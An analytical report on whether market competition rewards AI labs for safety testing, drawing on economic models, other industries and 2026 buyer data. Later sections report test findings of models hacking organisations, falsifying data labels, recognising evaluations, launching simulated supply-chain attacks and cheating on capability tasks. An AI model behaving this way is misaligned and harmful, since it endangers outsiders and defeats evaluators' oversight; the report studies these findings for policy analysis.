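Some tests make a model easier to sell. If testers find that a coding agent deletes files it was told to leave alone, fixing this protects the customer much more than the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. In the model, competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The lab may invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit.

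Tsoy's model has a single lab and leaves out catastrophes, so it can't show how competition between labs affects testing for dangerous capabilities. It does suggest that the market will encourage some tests much more than others. A lab has a much stronger commercial reason to check whether its AI model follows instructions than to check whether the AI model could help an attacker who isn't a customer.

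A lab that is well ahead can also take more care. In Armstrong's model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8. Safety lowers a team's score, so if the leader chose a higher level, the second team would be close enough to gain by cutting its own safety and competing.

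The lab in second place may be less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models competition between states. In the model, a capable but highly hostile laggard cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Commercial labs are presumably less hostile to each other than great powers are, so a lab that is behind is more likely to hold back. The paper also finds that safety improvements can partly or wholly cancel their own benefit by encouraging the use of riskier technology. For example, a lab with a better filter might release a model that it would otherwise have kept to itself.

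Adding more labs to a race may even make it safer. In Armstrong's model, this happens when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. With μ, the relative importance of skill, at 5 and enmity between teams at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

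Customers can also punish a careless lab more easily if they can switch to a competitor. Askell and colleagues think that a company able to keep out all competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop its systems responsibly, though it would still have some. A market with one seller also exposes all customers to the same faults at once. Having several sellers helps less if their models share the same weaknesses, and Choi and colleagues expect many to be shared because developers build AI systems in such similar ways.

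## What happened to safety in other industries when competition grew?

More competition made credit ratings less accurate and vehicle emissions tests more lenient. In English hospitals, it seems to have raised deaths from heart attacks in the 1990s and lowered them after 2006. American airlines began to compete freely on price in 1978, and their accident risk didn't rise. The results differ mainly because buyers differed in what they wanted and what they could see, and because some industries had a regulator that could stop a company from cutting safety too far.

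### Do airlines with less money have more accidents?

Until 1978, a federal agency controlled American air fares. Once airlines could set their own, critics feared they would skimp on safety to keep fares low. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes one critic, the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed safety.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link between profitability and safety using records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin the year before, because a crash would itself reduce profit in the year it happened. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation in this industry, an airline had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise,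 but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, which makes it hard to argue that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

The link seemed strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, a margin one percentage point lower was associated with 2 to 3% more accidents, while Rose found no clear effect for the six largest. Accidents are so rare that this difference between smaller and larger airlines could be chance, but it is clearer in records of less serious incidents. Rose suggests the difference may exist because large airlines can raise money more easily and because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets and enforces safety rules, supervises them more closely.

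Even if lower profits lead to more accidents, progress in aircraft and air traffic control could explain why accident risk did not rise after 1978. In one version of Rose's model, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year regardless of profits, so one ordinary year of progress was enough to offset a typical fall in an airline's margin. Competition could still have made flying less safe than it would otherwise have been. But Rose measured profits, not competition, and says the results do not argue for or against deregulation.

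A later study of 133 US airlines complicates the link with profits. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that, between 1990 and 2007, airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The most dangerous position would then be just short of a target, where small savings could still be enough to reach it. Madsen, the researcher, doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit. If the same is true of AI labs, OpenAI's huge losses are less worrying than revenue targets that a lab can just about reach, such as those Google can attach to its funding for Anthropic.

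### What if the customer wants a lenient answer?

Drivers choose which garage tests their car's emissions, and they usually want the car to pass. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Cleaner cars in some districts might explain the higher pass rates, but they wouldn't explain the greater loss of customers.

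The law set the emissions limit, but it relied on garages to apply it, and those garages competed for drivers. Bennett and colleagues expect this kind of leniency especially where firms have limited room to compete on price. If every garage has to charge $25, none can attract drivers by charging $20, and a reputation for easy passes is one of the few advantages left.

Credit rating agencies have a similar problem. They judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction, but only from 12% to 15% in most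 of the transport industry. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were higher and were a poorer guide to bond prices. A 14-point rise in Fitch's share went with a rating one step better for about one company in five, or one in nine in a stricter comparison. The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. When Fitch's share was 13%, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. At a share of 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures, the most dramatic in the study, come from fewer than 200 defaults. Using the full rating scale, Becker and Milbourn found that the difference in default risk between two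 common ratings narrowed less, from 2.4 times to 1.5 times.

The ratings had probably become worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Defaults there were not simply harder to predict, since company accounts predicted them just as well. Becker and Milbourn favour Klein and Leffler's theory that a good reputation is worth less when competition reduces future profits. An agency may also rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, and few people can tell in the meantime whether the rating was right.

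Competition seems to have helped in two related markets that Becker and Milbourn mention, stock analysis and the rating of insurance companies. Investors who use stock forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out if they were wrong. Insurance ratings improved when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the only established agency. Adding a second seller may therefore have a different effect from adding a third.

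### Why did hospital competition cost lives and later save them?

In 1991 the British government made public hospitals compete for contracts from health authorities and some family doctors, and they competed mainly on price. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times but raised the share of heart-attack patients who died. A 2003 version of the paper, which measured competition by the hospitals within a 30-minute drive, found that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition hardest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outweighed the lives that better medical technology saved. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) found a small effect in the same direction.

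From 2006, patients in England could choose among at least five hospitals for planned treatment, and the government fixed the price for each type of case. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied this reform in *Death by Market Power* (2013). According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), they found that 30-day survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. Spending per patient did not measurably rise. They estimated an annual gain of about 4,800 years of life, worth $479 million. In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper and colleagues also found that heart-attack deaths fell in more competitive areas after the reform.

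Fixed prices probably explain part of the reversal. Suppose a hospital receives £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,000. If it spends another £100 per patient on better care, its surplus per patient falls from £1,000 to £900, so the spending pays for itself if it attracts about 11% more patients. Now suppose hospitals set their own prices and a health authority can't see the difference in care. The hospital that spends the extra £100 has to charge more or earn less, and it gains no patients.

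Much else changed as well. The table draws on the comparison of the two periods by Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*

| | 1991–97 | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Hospitals and buyers negotiated them | The government set them |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, for planned treatment from 2006 |
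| Published information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, death rates and infection rates |
| Surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | The best-performing hospitals could |
| Outside checks on quality | None | Inspections and published targets |
| Funding | Limited growth | About 5% growth a year |

So much changed at once that nobody can say how much of the reversal came from fixed prices. Better information must have mattered too. In the 1990s, buyers could see prices and waiting times, but the government did not publish hospitals' heart-attack death rates until 1999.

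Using heart attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality is also open to criticism, because an ambulance usually takes the patient to the nearest suitable hospital. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies*, objects that nobody has adequately explained how competition for planned operations would improve emergency care. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relation between hospitals' overall death rates and how well their patients did after hernia and hip operations. They conclude only that patient choice did not make other care worse, a much weaker claim than that it saved lives. The same doubt applies to the 1990s. Propper and colleagues accept that hospitals may have neglected emergency care while improving the treatments they competed for.

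### How similar is business AI?

A business that buys access to a model is much like a health authority buying hospital care in the 1990s. It can see the price, the speed and the quality of the work, but it knows much less about whether the model would help an attacker. System cards could in principle inform buyers about safety, as published death rates did for hospitals. But a death rate summarises many cases that every hospital counts in the same way, whereas labs choose many of their own tests, and the worst harms from AI are too rare to produce a rate. Everyday faults, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files, become apparent much sooner than an over-generous bond rating does.

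Labs are also free to set their prices, as hospitals were in the 1990s. But the comparison is weaker here because patient care makes up most of a hospital's costs, while computing for safety seems to cost Anthropic only about 2% of its revenue. A lab could barely lower its prices by stopping its testing. Filters are more like patient care because their cost grows with every request.

Setting fixed prices for AI would not necessarily make labs more careful. Fixed prices helped in hospitals because patients wanted good care, but a garage that charges a fixed price for inspections has an incentive to attract drivers by passing their cars easily. Labs that couldn't compete on price would compete harder on whatever else customers notice, which includes reliability but also early releases and fewer refusals.

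The best comparison for an AI lab depends on who a fault harms. An airline that cuts maintenance endangers its own passengers, crew and aircraft, so its customers, staff and insurers all have reason to object. A lab is in a similar position when its agent damages a customer's files. Emissions tests are a closer comparison when a model helps a criminal attack strangers, because the harm falls on people other than the customer.

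That comparison is too harsh in one way. A driver with a dirty car benefits directly from a false pass, while very few businesses want a model that can help make a pathogen. They mostly dislike safeguards that block honest work. Labs' own staff may also resist misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a model in which markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if it provokes an emotional response. Frontier labs are few and large, but the idea may still apply to them. Their employees would presumably be horrified to help someone make a pathogen, but they are unlikely to react the same way to ending a round of tests three days early.

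AI labs do most of their own testing, so they don't need to find a lenient inspector. Outside evaluators that refuse payment from labs, as METR does, avoid the main weakness of credit ratings, but they still depend on labs for access. If labs chose and paid their own auditors, a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one, as a strict garage does.

The airlines also had to meet the FAA's safety rules however low fares went. Frontier labs largely write their own safety thresholds and judge whether their models cross them, so they have more freedom than a garage, which can misapply the emissions limit but can't change it. This makes Rose's result for the largest airlines only partly reassuring. Anthropic and Google can raise money easily, as large airlines could, but tight supervision may have kept those airlines safe when profits fell. AI would also be harder to supervise than aviation.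 The FAA could learn from decades of accidents and require changes to aircraft that stayed in service for years, while a lab's top model may be out of date in ten weeks.

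## Do business customers pay for safety?

When Menlo Ventures asked companies in 2024 why they had moved to a new AI model, 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison 2024). The shares add up to 173%, so companies could give several reasons. The survey seems to be only weak evidence that customers reward careful labs, because the four shares are close together and "security and safety" was a single category. A company worried about leaks of its own data would have chosen the same answer as one worried about bioweapons.

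### What does a buyer mean by safety?

A company that asks whether a model is safe is mostly concerned about its own losses. The table separates those losses from harm to other people.

| Concern | Who bears the harm | What the lab does before release | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The customer | Tests the security of its service and whether the model reveals private text | Contract terms and audits |
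| Reliability | The customer | Tests whether the model follows instructions and stays within its permissions | Most of it, in a trial |
| Resistance to attack | The customer | Tests whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can take over an agent | Some of it, in a trial |
| Legal cover | The customer | Writes contract terms, such as a promise to defend customers against copyright claims | The contract |
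| Help with weapons or hacking | Strangers | Tests for dangerous capabilities and misuse | Only what the lab publishes |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Tests for deception and interference with oversight | Only what the lab publishes |

Some safety tests protect both customers and outsiders. An agent that exceeds its permissions can damage a customer's database or break into someone else's, so both groups benefited when OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in tests of scope and authorisation. Customers benefit much less from tests of whether a model can help make weapons. A bank, for example, gains almost nothing from knowing that its model can't design a virus.

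Some invented numbers show how differently a bank would value two tests. The first lowers the yearly chance that an agent destroys $50 million of the bank's records from 0.5% to 0.1%, which is worth $200,000 a year to the bank. The second lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 100,000, which is worth $1 million to society but only $1 to a bank that would bear a millionth of the damage. Even a public-spirited bank has little reason to pay extra for the second test, since its money won't decide whether the lab runs it.

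### What do buyers tell surveyors?

Menlo's later reports put much less emphasis on safety. In the summer of 2025, Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at start-ups with at least $5 million in venture funding. It concluded that performance drove their choice of model, and it gave no new figure for security and safety. That December, Menlo's annual report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), attributed Anthropic's rise to its lead in coding, after a survey of about 500 US decision-makers. In November 2026, Menlo Ventures summed up the market as "money follows capability". Buyers may still care about safety as much as they did in 2024, but Menlo no longer uses it to explain which labs win customers.

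In May 2025, the venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. Interviewees stressed security heavily. One said that most models were now good enough for most tasks, which made price more important. The same reasoning could apply to security, since buyers can choose on other grounds once several models do the job.

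In the firm's next survey, published in January 2026, more than a third of large companies preferred closed models to open-weight ones. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find data security among the reasons. About 80% of the companies were comfortable using models that a lab hosted itself, up from about 40% in March 2024. S&P Global (2025) found that cost, privacy and trust were significant obstacles to AI projects, and 29% of organisations named budget limits and confidence in accuracy.

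These answers are about the buyer's own data, money and results. A better survey would ask buyers to choose between two equally capable models, one of which costs slightly more because outside experts spent three weeks testing whether it could help people make or use weapons.

### Do contracts and questionnaires ask about it?

Large companies now buy models much as they buy other software, using checklists and formal evaluations, according to Wang, Xu and colleagues. These checklists could easily include questions about dangerous-capability tests, and a few big customers asking the same question might have more effect than any survey. But companies rarely publish their checklists, so it is hard to know how many ask about these tests.

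Plenty of AI spending also starts outside the purchasing department, with individual users who don't send the lab a questionnaire. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications comes through individual users who adopt a product first, compared with 7% for traditional software. The share may be close to 40% if it includes employees who pay with their own cards.

Contract terms are just as private. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advises companies that buy technology to have contracts and operations that can survive a supplier's dispute with a government. Both the protections and the advice are about the risk of losing a supplier.

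Insurance could in principle give a company more reason to care about harm to strangers whom it might have to compensate, if insurers charged more for using a poorly tested model. But Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. If it can't, insurers can hardly set a useful price for the worst cases.

### What did customers do in 2026?

Payments are a better guide than surveys to what customers value. Several times in 2026, customers learned something about a lab that could have led them to leave it. The table uses Ramp's monthly figures for the share of American businesses on its platform that paid each lab. Each change comes from a single edition of Ramp's index.

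| Month | What had happened | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Up 6.3 points to 30.6% | About flat at 35.2% |
| June | Anthropic withdrew two models on government orders | Up 1.4 points to 42.4% | Down 0.1 points to 39.5% |
| August | Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by Claude in July | Up 0.34 points to 43.8% | Up 0.09 points to 39.8% |
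| October | Both labs disclosed more incidents | Up 1.1 points to 44.8% | Flat at 40.6% |

### The Pentagon's label

The dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category that federal rules created for adversaries who might sabotage a system. (The courts have since disagreed about whether the label is lawful.)

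PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Pentagon Sanctions Expose Enterprise AI's Emerging Vendor Risks* put the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost at $200 million, about what the company earned in one day in the third quarter. It predicted that the label would create extra compliance work for every company that does business with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that two large contractors were calm. Lockheed Martin expected little effect because it didn't depend on any single supplier of models, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence.

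Anthropic then had its best month on record. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". Some customers may have admired a company that gave up government business to keep its limits. But Anthropic had also set a record the month before, so the dispute may have added nothing. And the label gave ordinary businesses no reason to think Claude had become more dangerous.

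### The June withdrawal

The June withdrawal came closer to involving the kind of safety that protects outsiders. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a Mythos model, which Anthropic sold as its most advanced. Anthropic withdrew both for everyone rather than try to enforce the restriction among its users and staff, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The exact trigger was unclear, but the dispute followed claims that people could get around Fable 5's guardrails and reach Mythos-level hacking abilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

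Anthropic's share rose after a public claim that its safeguards had failed. If customers paid for strong safeguards, the claim should have lost it some business. Ramp's economist Kharazian had predicted the rise, telling TechCrunch "If anything, it'll probably boost them" because buyers often take scrutiny by regulators as proof that a model is powerful. On this view, bad news about a model's dangerous abilities attracts buyers.

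The June figures are a weak test, however. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only that month, so few companies can have depended on it yet, and its other models stayed on sale. Businesses made little use of Fable 5 even after it returned, which Ramp attributed to its price. Ramp's figures also don't measure how much revenue Anthropic lost during the 19 days or track what foreign customers did. Fortune (2026) reported that David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, thought some foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries. Info-Tech, which advises IT buyers, treated the episode mainly as a supply issue, observing that Google now had the only frontier model free of "government strings".

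### The agent incidents

In July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude reached the open internet. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) describes how the models hacked three organisations.

Anthropic's growth slowed after the disclosure. Its share on Ramp rose by an average of 1.25 points a month in June and July, but by only 0.34 points in August. If the disclosure caused the whole slowdown, Anthropic's share was 0.9 points lower than it would otherwise have been, equal to about 2% of its customers. The true effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI's growth slowed too and Ramp found that businesses in general were adopting AI more slowly. Ramp also did not connect the August dip in spending by the heaviest users to the incidents.

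Anthropic's share seems not to have changed in September, when it gave more details of its response, while OpenAI's rose by almost a point. The difference could be a delayed penalty for Anthropic, but it could just as easily be the effect of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's price cuts, which arrived the same month. In October, with more incidents in the news from both labs, Anthropic's share rose again. Kharazian reports that businesses also spent slightly more on tokens from each lab that month, even though prices were falling.

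These figures could miss cases where a company restricted its use of AI but kept its supplier. A bank that banned agents but kept its chat subscriptions would still count as a customer. Many companies may have reacted this way, since the advice they got was to change how they used agents, not to switch suppliers. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) told businesses to limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and prepare to recover from mistakes.

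Most businesses may not have needed to change much. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), Ramp's researchers found that businesses' token use follows the working week, as their card spending does, and falls sharply outside it. They conclude that people still direct and supervise most of the work. An employee who watches an agent can stop it before it does much damage.

The July incidents also happened in Anthropic's own tests, and the organisations Claude hacked were not customers using it at the time. A customer could reasonably have worried that the same model might overstep in its own systems, but it hadn't lost anything. Switching would not have helped much either, because the obvious alternative was OpenAI, which had incidents of its own. SpaceXAI was another alternative. Its share of Ramp businesses grew by 0.94 points, its fastest growth in a year, in the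 month it released Grok 4.5 without safety information, so those buyers evidently didn't insist on reading a system card.

### Do regulated companies pay a premium?

Banks, hospitals and law firms have the best reasons to pay for a careful supplier, because regulators and clients hold them responsible for mistakes. Anthropic should benefit most. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calls safety central to the company's brand. InterCapital, an investment firm, asserts that Anthropic's public benefit status, its trust and its published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers screen suppliers for governance. The claim about defence is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's label.

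Ramp's figures for March partly support this view. Among finance companies, 52% paid Anthropic and 46% paid OpenAI, although OpenAI still led among businesses overall. But Anthropic's lead was bigger in the information sector (63% to 54%), which includes software companies, and these face far lighter regulation than banks. Anthropic also led in professional services (47% to 44%), and OpenAI led in every other sector, presumably including healthcare. The three sectors where Anthropic led were those that had adopted AI most widely, which explains the pattern better than regulation does.

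Rolfes, too, says Anthropic has yet to achieve large deployments in finance and healthcare, and describes them as its next test. He expects incidents with agents to matter to investors through legal liability, slower deployments and damaged trust. A serious accident inside a customer's own systems would therefore test customers' loyalty much more than anything that happened in 2026.

List prices don't show a premium for safety either. Anthropic charges the same input and output rates for Fable 5.2 as OpenAI does for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's reputation for safety could be bringing it more customers instead of higher prices, but its strength in coding explains its growth at least as well. Separating the two effects would require comparing equally capable models from labs with different reputations for safety.

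Companies do pay more for some kinds of trust. In 2025 Menlo Ventures said open-weight models had stalled partly because businesses were reluctant to use Chinese companies' APIs, along with weaker performance and technical difficulty. Yet American businesses now spend most of their open-weight model budgets on Chinese models, which other companies can host. Many buyers seem to care much more about who holds their data than about how the developer tested the model.

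The evidence therefore suggests that business customers pay for their own protection but not for other people's. Their demands still help outsiders when the same test protects both, and that overlap should grow as businesses give agents more access to their systems. But customer demand does little to encourage tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

### When privacy and public safety conflict

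Some of what business customers want makes other people less safe. Some companies insist on zero data retention, which means the lab deletes their requests and answers immediately. This makes abuse harder to detect, and so does private access through Bedrock.

Anthropic has tried to satisfy both sides with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero retention with automatic monitoring for misuse, according to a September report (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The system was in public beta by late November. It looks for misuse across many requests while conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). A company can use it to discover that an employee or someone with a stolen password is misusing Claude. It is presumably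 less useful when the company itself is planning an attack, because the company also holds the evidence.

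## Has testing before release become shorter or thinner?

Customers mostly reward tests that protect them, so labs in a hurry are most likely to cut back on tests for harm to other people. In 2025 OpenAI gave some testers days, compared with the months GPT-4's testers had. The 2026 record is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed safety reports on or near release day for many of their models, and OpenAI used computing to search for weaknesses far more extensively than people could by hand. But one outside group had only three days to study OpenAI's top model, and an important question about that model was still unresolved when customers got it.

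### What happened in 2025?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some got less than a week with a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The new model was o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one of the testers said.

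OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That could well be true of anything software can check. But one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week-long test would have to be much better designed to find the same capabilities.

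GPT-4 is a demanding comparison, though, because no other company was selling a model nearly as good when OpenAI was testing it, and the testers probably had to invent many of their methods. Outside testers also had short windows before o3. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, according to a METR page that Longterm Wiki has preserved.

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without a safety report at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card 22 days later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was available only through the API, so the companies building products on it had no safety report to read. A lab may have run its tests even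 if it published no report, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

### How often did labs release models in 2026, and what did they publish?

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was publishing a safety document on the day of most releases. Some were full reports, such as *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Others covered updates, such as *GPT-5.6* (2026) in August and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic had a full card for its mid-range Sonnet 5 online by release day and published the one for Opus 5 within a day of launch.

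The table lists the main releases from the two labs and the outside testers they or others have named. METR measures how well models work on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability and unwanted behaviour, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio checks whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Gray Swan uses hidden instructions to attack agents.

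| Date in 2026 | Release | Since the lab's previous release | Safety document | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (preview) | About two months | Preview card, later a full card | METR, SecureBio |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Under 30 days | Full card | Card has a section on outside testing |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 24 days | Full card | AISI |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 update for ChatGPT | 41 days | Card for the update | |
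| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 days | | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 28 days | Full card | Apollo (three days), AISI, SecureBio, Gray Swan, four private firms |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 days | Appendix to Astra's card | |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 days | | Outside groups, according to Anthropic |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 days | Safety section in the announcement | |
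| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | 8 days | Card for the update | |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 19 days | Addendum to Astra's card | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Up to 48 days | | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 22 days | Full card | AISI |

A model with an empty cell may still have been tested, and the results may have been written up. Apollo's three days are the only duration in the table because evaluators often don't report how long they tested, as METR didn't in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

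OpenAI's releases became much more frequent after Astra. The two gaps between releases before Astra lasted 41 and 28 days, and the five after it averaged 15 days. Anthropic's releases show no such trend. Google also released models in quick succession, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon coming out eight days apart in November.

OpenAI may have started testing GPT-6.1 Sol before it released GPT-6 Sol, so testing could have lasted longer than the seven days between the two releases. In that case, the tests would have overlapped. If OpenAI had tested each model for three weeks, its testers would have been working on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and the October update at the same time between 16 and 22 September.

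### What were outside testers unable to find out?

Apollo's testing of Astra is the clearest case of a short window limiting what testers could conclude. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had a near-final version of the model for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing window was so short.

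The other reason was that Astra often recognised the tests. At the highest effort setting, in about half of Apollo's samples, its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A model that behaves well when it detects a possible test may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo ran at least 30,000 trials of the one task, including controls, so it evidently had plenty of computing power, but it did not have much time to investigate what the results meant.

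AISI also tested Astra before release and found a problem that it had not finished investigating by launch day. In simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be open by accident, Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It created fake identities and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The attacks occurred in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly.

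Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the result would be much less worrying. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) came out on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, and reports that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. (AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking, so it measured what the model would try and not what a customer could get it to do.)

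OpenAI deserves credit for printing AISI's main findings in the card on launch day. Waiting for the follow-up would have delayed the launch, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two days earlier. Whether that influenced OpenAI's decision not to wait is unknown.

A similar problem affects late fixes. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that AISI could not run the tests needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration." If the launch date is fixed, the more faults testers find, the more the lab has to change at the end and the less time it has to check the version customers will use.

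More days of testing would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model repeatedly cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

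| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on the general trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared. By November, METR's researchers were describing the difficulty as a general one in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

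METR also noted that a later model that appears to misbehave less may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't show which is true, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems. OpenAI did not change METR's conclusions, but it had a legal right to block any that depended on confidential information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

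### Have tests become thinner as well as shorter?

In some ways, testing before release has become deeper. OpenAI now gives some outside groups early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to the model's reasoning. Testers can learn much more from these than from the finished product. The four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards could also see which layer had blocked an attempt. None got past the safeguards in a way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

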